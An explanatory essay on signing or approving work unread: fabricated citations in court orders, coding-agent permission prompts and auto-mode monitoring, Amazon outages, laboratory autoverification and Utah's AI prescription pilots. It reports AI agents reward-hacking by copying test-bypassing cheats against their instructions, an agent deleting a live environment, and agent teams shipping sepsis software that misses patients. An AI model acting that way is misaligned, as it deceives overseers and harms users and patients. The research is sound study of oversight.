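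Bonar explained that she had assumed the court had vetted the citations because they were in its official record, but her own side had put them there. James Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the California Court of Appeal, names this process in his title, *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026). Each document made the next reader less suspicious, and a commissioner's approval made a blogger's invention look like settled law. A signed report can mislead colleagues in the same way, but a court order can also mislead other courts and lawyers.

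In March 2026 the appeal court held that a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases abuses her discretion. It still upheld the order, finding that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had drafted and submitted the order and never warned the commissioner. The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. Judges in the same appellate district had imposed fines of $1,500 and $1,750 in two earlier cases of fabricated authority, but the court thought Bonar's conduct was significantly more serious because she had defended the fabrication and had still not fully explained where the extra details came from.

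### Why a court might hold silence against a party

The judges distinguished forfeiture from waiver, in which a person knowingly gives up a right. A party forfeits an argument by failing to raise it in time, whether or not the party knew about it. So the court only had to decide who should bear the loss when nobody had checked, and it could do that without pretending that Torres had approved of *Twigg*.

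One reason to make the party that didn't object bear the loss is that mistakes are easiest to correct in the trial court. Torres's lawyer could have looked up two cases before submitting the order, and the judges were confident that an objection would have prevented the error. If a party could raise the point for the first time on appeal, it might also notice a fake case, say nothing, and bring it up only if the ruling went against it.

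Torres did more than stay silent, since his lawyer drafted the order. If fabricated citations always led to reversal, a losing party whose lawyer drafted the order could get a second hearing by including one. Nobody accused Torres's lawyer of doing this, but a court would find it hard to tell a deliberate fake from an oversight. The judges added that excusing the forfeiture would also excuse the lawyer's failure to verify what she submitted.

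It is hard to treat the draft as the lawyer's own work, though, because her job was to write down what the commissioner had decided. Nobody made a transcript, so it is impossible to tell whether the commissioner mentioned the two cases aloud. If the commissioner did, the lawyer could not honestly have left them out without saying so. The lawyer should still have warned the court, but she would have been recording its mistake rather than introducing one.

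*H.C. v. Contreras*, which another division of the California Court of Appeal decided two months later, also casts some doubt on the judges' confidence that an objection would have worked. After four days of evidence on whether a boy needed a protective order against his father, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited an invented case and misstated the law on domestic violence. The mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge about both errors. The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied the passage into her decision. Extracts in Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer* show that she changed "Bethany" to "Mother" but kept a spacing error.

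The appeal court reversed that ruling and ordered that a different judge take over the case. The mother had done everything the forfeiture rule requires of a party, which preserved her right to appeal but did not prevent the error. She still had to appeal before her son could get a decision based on real law.

Forfeiture also has an awkward effect on who bears the consequences. Torres lost his appeal because of his lawyer's mistake, while Munoz, whose side had introduced the fake cases, kept the ruling in her favour. The penalty fell on Bonar. The judges called the circumstances "highly unusual", which suggests they did not intend every missed fabrication to lead to forfeiture. If they had, someone in Payne's position could lose an argument against a life sentence because her lawyer failed to spot the prosecutor's fabrications.

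### The argument for automatic reversal

A month before the Torres Campos ruling, Mixon (2026) argued for the opposite approach in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*. He wants California to treat fabricated authority as "per se reversible error", so an appeal court would set the order aside without asking whether the fake case had affected the outcome.

The title alludes to a rule that lets an appeal court uphold a correct result even if the trial judge gave the wrong reasons, much as a drunk driver may still get the passenger home. Mixon objects that an appeal court cannot judge the route if it "cannot trust the map". If a judge misreads a real precedent, the appeal court can read it and assess how much the mistake mattered. If the precedent is invented, the court can only guess how much weight the judge would have given to a factor such as the emotional stability of a dog's owners without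 the invented case that made it crucial.

Automatic reversal would also stop lawyers from benefiting when an opponent fails to notice a fake case. Currently, at least in California, a lawyer who gets a fake case past the opponent and the judge may keep the win. Other people also have an interest in whether a court has stated the law correctly, so it is odd to let one party's silence settle the matter.

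*Shahid* comes closest to this position. The wife had argued that the order was "void on its face". The Georgia judges vacated it because of a defect apparent on its face, but they did not declare it void. A void order never had any legal force, whereas people must generally obey a reversible order until a court sets it aside. If one fake citation made an order void, a parent who found one in a custody ruling might ignore the ruling. Mixon proposes reversal, which avoids this problem.

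Automatic reversal could be wasteful. In *Payne* the trial court only had to issue a new order, but in *Shahid* it had to hold another hearing, and witnesses may forget or move away before a second hearing. Mixon's argument that review becomes impossible would not fit an order that cited nine real cases, plus an invented one for a point that nobody disputes. It also does not fit *Henry County Schools*, where the appeal court could work out from genuine law that the district was immune.

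The California test of reliance "in material part" handles these situations better, because it spares an order in which the fake case made no real difference. Courts could reasonably combine it with a forfeiture rule that applies only to a party whose own lawyer wrote the false passage or knew about it. That would fit the results in *Torres Campos*, *Contreras* and *Payne*, but it would still leave a signed order in the San Diego court's files that cites two cases no court decided. The appeal court could have avoided that by asking the commissioner to restate her reasons, without giving Torres a new hearing.

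### When missing a fabrication costs the other side its fees

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal imposed a milder consequence for silence. Sylvia Noland had sued over unpaid wages and commission and lost. Her lawyer used AI tools to draft the appeal briefs and did not read the cases they cited. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

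Most of the cases were real, so a quick search for their names would have found nothing wrong. One quotation, for example, purported to explain the purpose of a rule on summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial. The decision cited for it exists but never mentions summary judgment. Someone had to open the decision and look for the quoted words to catch the error.

The defendants' lawyers answered Noland's arguments on their merits and did not report the fabrications. The court upheld the judgment for the defendants and fined Noland's lawyer, but it did not make him pay the defendants' legal fees, because their lawyers had missed the fabrications too. It also did not dismiss the appeal as a punishment, since nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done.

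This arrangement gives opposing lawyers a reason to check without making a client lose an otherwise good case. The incentive is modest, because a lawyer cannot know whether checking will turn anything up, and the client has to pay for the time. The arrangement also leaves the defendants with the cost of answering a brief full of invented material. The judges in *Shahid*, quoting an earlier federal case, observed that the opponent of someone who submits fake opinions wastes time and money exposing them.

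The *Noland* court put the main duty on the person who files, holding that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The judges in *Torres Campos* applied this rule to proposed orders, where they thought it especially important.

### Who has to check a proposed order

Since September 2025, a California standard has told judges who use generative AI in deciding cases to take reasonable steps to verify the material, including material that others prepare for them. Eight days after their ruling, the *Torres Campos* judges added a note to the opinion saying that the standard appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. On that reading, it does not cover a judge who signs an order that a lawyer drafted with AI. The judges thought it equally important for courts to verify the citations in those orders, and recommended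 that the state's Judicial Council or another appropriate committee consider rules for this.

In Georgia, trial judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Fulton County Superior Court, 2026) governs motions, briefs and proposed orders in all her cases. Its rules on certifying citations apply to lawyers and to people who represent themselves.

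## Software changes and agent actions approved without being read

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work until it finishes a task. A programmer who works with one may have to approve hundreds of steps in a day, while a judge may sign a few orders. People have two chances to stop the agent from doing damage.

A person can review a coding agent's work before the agent acts and again when the work is finished. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Finished changes go into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the shared code, and a colleague reads them before they go into the product. This second review comes too late for actions that take effect at once, such as deleting a database.

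Both are hold defaults, and a team can turn either into a release default. A user who is tired of prompts can click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, or switch the checks off. A project can merge each change automatically once its tests pass, without requiring anyone to read it. A user can also leave the settings alone and click "approve" without looking.

### How often users approve

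Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier company figure of 93 percent. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

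People tend to approve an agent's actions automatically more often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise a competent agent if someone is actually watching.

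A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more telling, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents. Part of the gap must come from what users are being asked to approve, as people can dislike a plan for many reasons and most commands are routine. Still, the same users evidently do read requests that come less often and are put in terms they care about.

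### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6 percent).

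Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, in which a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that the tester had approved. It allowed six that the tester had rejected, and both the classifier and the tester allowed the remaining 110.

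The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That is not far above the 3 percent of ordinary prompts that users reject.

The testers were working in someone else's test environment and had nothing at stake, so developers may do better on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and people use it more when it interrupts them less. Its data from real use also favor auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

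Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In this mode, the agent's actions go ahead unless they are blocked, and the main check is a machine rather than the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The difficult cases therefore go to the same person who did badly on routine prompts, although a prompt that follows a string of blocks is at least a sign that something is wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

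### Code review, and why steering is not reviewing

When coding agents stop less often to ask for approval, people have more code to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which someone is supposed to read. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software shipped, because human review was the bottleneck.

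Some of that code skips review. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells a tool for scanning code. It found that 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it to the project's history. Some of the others may count on a colleague to catch problems later, and that colleague may assume the author has already checked the code.

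Company statistics on AI-written code give little indication of how much of it anyone read. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

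The second figure, 88 percent, measures how much the agents depend on people, not how much of the code people review. Steering means telling the agent what to build, correcting its course or choosing between its proposals, mostly before the final code exists, while reviewing means examining that final code. An engineer can steer for an hour and merge the result unread. Someone who has steered is also a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, because a mistake in their own instructions will look to them like a correct feature. The other 12 percent of changes may still have been read carefully before they were merged. The 88 percent would probably fall as the agents improved, even if Google's engineers reviewed as much as before.

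### Amazon's outages

According to press reports in early 2026, Amazon added human approval after AI tools contributed to outages. Amazon disputes much of this and gives a different account of each of the two episodes.

In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, and the AI tools had an operator's permissions with no mandatory peer review. The Stack quotes a senior employee who said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

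Amazon replied that the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or none. But it also confirmed that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. In both accounts, nobody else had to approve the action before it took effect. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, whether a person or an AI agent took the action.

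The second episode was much larger. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in March 2026, including six hours when shoppers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* (The Safety Mag) gives reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

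A briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg says someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

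Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. That could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the reviews applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with the reported sign-off rule, which was specifically about AI.

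Amazon's own statements confirm that it added peer review after the December incident, but not that unreviewed AI code broke the shop in March or that senior sign-off followed. This evidence doesn't support attributing the 6.3 million lost orders to AI.

Amazon's version of the March incident is still a case of unchecked AI output, and in some ways a harder one. Advice reaches the system as a human engineer's own decision, so it bypasses the approval points for agent actions and pull requests. A rule about "AI-assisted changes" would cover it only if the engineer mentioned that the idea came from an AI. A second reader who knew the system might have spotted the bad advice whatever its source, which is a reason to base extra review on what a change could break. But senior engineers have limited time, and if they have to sign off on every AI-assisted change, many will sign without reading,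 like the overloaded experts Tate and Yang interviewed.

### When the approver is a test and the reader is another agent

Increasingly, the next reader of AI-written code is another AI agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents respond to work that an automatic check has already accepted. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

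Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In the team versions, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The software labelled each submission "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Nobody had read the accepted code, so the label worked like approval in a project that merges whatever passes its tests.

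The main experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| No cheat, but a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

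Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted", and some gave the label as their reason ("past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable"). A model's stated reasons can be unreliable, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. They suggest that agents treated a passed test as permission, much as Roxanne Bonar assumed that someone must have vetted the citations in a court's record.

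Acceptance can't be the whole cause, because rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid's other explanation is that the file gives agents a method, because it contains working code that passes the faulty test, which every honest solution fails. If so, leaving a rejected change where other agents can read it spreads the idea, even though the change itself is blocked. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

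Objections were much less effective once the system had automatically approved a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When the same warning was about a cheat the system had already accepted, 82 percent copied it.

These results come from programming tasks with a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the broken test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

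### When every agent checks only its own part

Agents that do not cheat can still let a harmful product through if each assumes that someone else is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured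 what the agents gave up.

Software from teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software from a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a model's general ability did not predict how its teams would behave.

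Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84 percent. The evidence was weaker for the news task, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour.

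Adding reviewers who could send back submissions did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. It helped more to name one coder agent as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished product, including what the submissions did together, and able to change any file, even other agents' work. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. A human team can also miss problems in the whole system if five people each approve a change to their own component and nobody tries the product.

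### The case for reading less

Many software teams could reasonably rely less on human review of individual changes. Automated tests run the same way on the five-hundredth change as on the first, and a team can often undo a bad change in minutes. In a staged rollout, the team releases a change to a small share of users, watches for errors, and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault that blocks checkout reaches 1 percent of shoppers for ten minutes, the shop loses about a thousandth of the orders it would lose if the fault reached everybody for 100 minutes. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let one engineer's error spread further than it should have, and containing that error would have helped even if every reviewer had missed it.

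A tired reader adds little to these safeguards. Anthropic's experiment supports this for permission prompts, where the human check was clearly worse than the automatic one. It doesn't show that people are equally bad at reviewing pull requests, which give them more context and arrive less often.

Each safeguard also has gaps. A test catches only what its author thought of, and Vaid's agents show what can happen when the test is wrong. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. James Andersen, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, describes rushed developers whose AI-written code passes a test of one component but works badly with the rest of the system. A staged rollout catches faults that show up quickly, such as crashes and failed payments, but a security hole or a slightly wrong interest calculation may produce no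 error message. Some harm, such as a leak of customers' data, also can't be undone once a fault is found.

This suggests moving human attention to where it helps most: the plan, access to production, irreversible actions, and changes whose failures would be slow to appear. A team has to decide in advance which changes those are, because a busy developer deciding case by case will tend to judge the current change safe. Some developers already make this kind of distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he turns the prompts back on and checks each review himself.

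## Laboratory results released without review under written rules

A hospital laboratory can send doctors hundreds of blood results a day that nobody in the laboratory has read, and it does not have to claim that anyone has. It uses autoverification, the release of results under validated written rules without individual review. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), describes a process that accepts or rejects results for automatic delivery to the patient's record, using criteria the laboratory has set in advance.

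Laboratories release results that meet the criteria by default and hold the rest for a technologist, whose job is to find out why they failed. Cigna also sorted claims by written rules, but its doctors signed the ones that failed without reading them.

### From the analyser to the patient's record

A result typically goes out unread only if it passes all of these checks:

1. The instrument has passed quality control, which means it recently gave the right answer for a sample of known concentration.
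2. The instrument raised no warning flag about this sample.
3. The result is within the range that the instrument can measure reliably.
4. The result is within the laboratory's limits for automatic release. These exclude critical values, which are so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger.
5. The result is reasonably close to the patient's previous one. Laboratories call this a delta check.

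Some laboratories also compare different tests on the same blood. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes rules that a Turkish university laboratory uses to detect clotted samples, delayed samples and contamination with EDTA, an additive that stops blood from clotting in some collection tubes. EDTA is often added as a potassium salt and binds calcium, so a little of it in the wrong tube raises the measured potassium and lowers the measured calcium.

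Suppose a laboratory releases potassium results between 3.0 and 6.0 millimoles per litre, provided they have changed by no more than 1.0 since the last test. (The limits here are only illustrative.) Two patients' samples arrive:

| Check | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Passed | Passed |
| Instrument flags | None | None |
| Measurable range, 1.0 to 10.0 | 4.3, inside | 5.8, inside |
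| Release limits, 3.0 to 6.0 | Inside | Inside |
| Change from previous result | 0.2 (from 4.1) | 1.6 (from 4.2) |
| Calcium in the same sample | Normal | Implausibly low |
| Outcome | Released | Held |

The system would have released Patient B's potassium result of 5.8 if it had checked that result alone. It holds the result because of her previous result and her calcium, and a technologist who sees the potassium and calcium together will suspect EDTA contamination and ask for fresh blood. If the result had gone out, a doctor might have given her a drug to lower a potassium level that was already normal.

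The rules also miss some errors. If a nurse swaps the labels on two tubes and both patients have normal potassium, both results will pass every check. A technologist reading the numbers would probably miss the swap too.

### Who authorises the rules, and what can suspend them

Each laboratory sets its own rules. CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* gives a framework for designing and validating them to suit its patients. A laboratory that used limits suited to healthy people having a check-up would hold a large share of the results from a kidney ward for manual review.

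A named doctor decides to let results go unread. At one American hospital, the *Dearborn Laboratory Auto Technical Auto-Validation Of Abbott Architect Results* procedure allows results into the record "without human review" only after the medical director has signed the validation. At another laboratory, *AutoVerification Validation* requires the medical director to set the criteria and staff to then try them on at least twenty samples per instrument in a test environment. A third laboratory's *Auto verification policy* requires validation before anyone switches the system on, then every year and after any change of equipment, tests or settings.

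Testing can accidentally release results if the software is already connected to patients' records. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* therefore advise laboratories to check every rule while the main computer system is still holding the results back.

Staff must also be able to stop automatic release when something goes wrong. In the laboratory that uses the procedure *Autoverification*, they click a stop button for the affected instrument and divert patients' samples from it until someone fixes the problem. The laboratory never releases critical values automatically. CLSI's 2006 draft guideline has separate sections on selectively suppressing autoverification and on periodically revalidating the rules.

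The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many US laboratories, covers autoverification in its *Laboratory General Checklist*. Its inspectors look for the director's approval, records of testing and a way to suspend release quickly. An auditor can therefore find out who decided to release results without review, and on what evidence. The individual results do not name anyone as having read them.

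### How many results skip the technologist

Published release rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that the rules released 71.1 percent of tests, but only 21 percent of tubes had every result released. Laboratories run several tests on most tubes, and a technologist has to look at the tube if even one result is held. Rates also differ by test, with 97.7 percent of LDL cholesterol results released and 89.6 percent of sodium results. Results were most often held because they fell outside the release limits, and next most often because they failed a delta check, which compares a result with the patient's previous one.

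*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* covers 83,699 samples from July to December 2017. In July, each of four clotting tests passed autoverification in 92 to 94 percent of samples, but all four passed in only 78 percent. Over the six months, all four passed in an average of 78.86 percent of samples.

*Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compares two delta checks on about 48,000 samples. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months and is reported as a percentage. A delta check holds a result for review if it differs too much from the patient's previous one. One check held any result that had changed by more than 8.5 percent of its previous value, and the other held any that had changed by more than 0.5 percentage points. The second would have held results from 1,618 patients that the first let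 through. The first is more lenient for people with badly controlled diabetes, because it allows a change of 0.85 points when the previous value was 10 percent.

A release rate shows how much reading a laboratory saves, but not how many released results were wrong. In the HbA1c study, experienced operators examined the samples that one version of the system had held and confirmed that each had broken a rule. To find mistaken releases, somebody has to check the results that passed for errors the rules cannot detect.

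Human reviewers would also miss some of those errors. The Turkish laboratory handles about 1,100 samples for routine biochemistry, and its researchers cite fatigue as a risk and consider manual checking subjective. Releasing unremarkable results without review gives technologists more time for the ones that need explaining.

### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

Some developers have applied the same idea to medical images. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest.

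A Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on films of 1,529 patients from four hospitals and published the results in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. Three chest radiologists decided which films were abnormal. ChestLink did not clear 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, which radiologists could have skipped and which made up 7.8 percent of all the films.

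ChestLink would also have cleared the other ten abnormal films, one of which showed a critical finding. About one in 13 of the 130 reports it would have issued alone would have been wrong, which is much less reassuring than 99.1 percent. But the hospitals' original reports had identified only 72.3 percent of the abnormal films. Some of that gap may reflect findings that busy radiologists saw but thought too trivial to mention.

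In 2024 the team published a second study, which tested a different company's software on films from 1,961 patients. The software could clear 24.5 percent of the unremarkable films at a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, and 52.7 percent of them at a sensitivity of 98 percent. A hospital can choose the sensitivity, much as a laboratory chooses its release limits. But sensitivity does not measure how serious the misses are. When the researchers set the software to miss as many abnormal films as the hospitals' reports had missed, 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the reports' misses.

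Both studies ran the software on old films, so no patient received an unread report. They estimate how often the software would be wrong but cannot show whether the treating doctor would have noticed an error in time.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has agreed to let AI systems work towards issuing prescriptions that no doctor reads first. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a rule while a company tests a product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and the service launched in January 2026.

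The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system searches a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

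Physicians check every prescription at first and then progressively fewer. Two other Utah pilots have similar stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes Legion Health's pilot for prescription renewals, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla Health's pilot for first-time acne prescriptions.

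| Pilot | Physician reads before release | Physician reads after release | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as first agreed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98 percent agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99 percent agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample each week |

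In the middle stage, a physician still reads everything, but the patient may already have taken the drug by then. Pharmacists can stop a doubtful renewal earlier. Doctronic must tell them that an AI system produced the renewal, and they can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

The state has since made Doctronic's first stage stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is closer to laboratory practice, because 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well the system renews antidepressants. Even after 250 faultless renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal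 heart rhythms.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97 percent of the time. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it referred to a physician instead.

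Neither 91 nor 97 percent would meet Legion's 98 percent requirement. Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so a high threshold may be hard for anyone to reach. Automation bias can also inflate agreement. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

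About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reading every renewal. The agreement's initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

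### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the charge that patients were already in danger, but the board was also worried about what would happen once the reviews stopped. The department replied that each stage would have to prove safe before the next one began, and it offered to show the board the data. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

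A laboratory's delta check uses a result already on file, whereas Doctronic relies heavily on what patients say about their own health, and a patient may not know that a recent kidney test shows their usual dose is now unsafe. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The state's slides to the board list better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot.

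Utah also handles signatures differently from a laboratory. The state says in its published answers that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. In the later stages, the name will therefore appear on renewals that the physician has not seen before they go out and, in most cases, will never see. The state has been open about this, and the pharmacist knows that the renewal came from an AI, but the name could still mislead a doctor who later reads the patient's record.

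### Which parts work for generated text

A laboratory can set limits for potassium because each result is a single number and physiologists know what values to expect in a living person. No range check would have caught the false statement in the London patient's record that he probably had angina, because it was an ordinary medical sentence, true of many other people.

Some of the other checks have rough equivalents. Software could compare a new summary with the patient's earlier record and hold it if diabetes appeared without a supporting test result. It could also check that a drug is on an approved list, that a dose is within the usual range or that a cited court case exists. These rules can stop documents, but a document that passes them may still be wrong. The brief in *Noland* mostly cited real cases and attributed invented quotations to them.

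A document is also more like a tube of blood than a single test, because one bad statement can spoil it. If each of ten statements in a letter independently has a 97 percent chance of being right, only about 74 percent of such letters will contain no errors.

Developers sometimes use a second AI model where a laboratory would use a fixed limit. Under Doctronic's safety plan, a language model reviews every patient's conversation. A model can catch mistakes that no simple rule describes, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. But developers have to test a model on many cases to learn what it will miss, whereas anyone can work out in advance which results a limit of 6.0 will hold.

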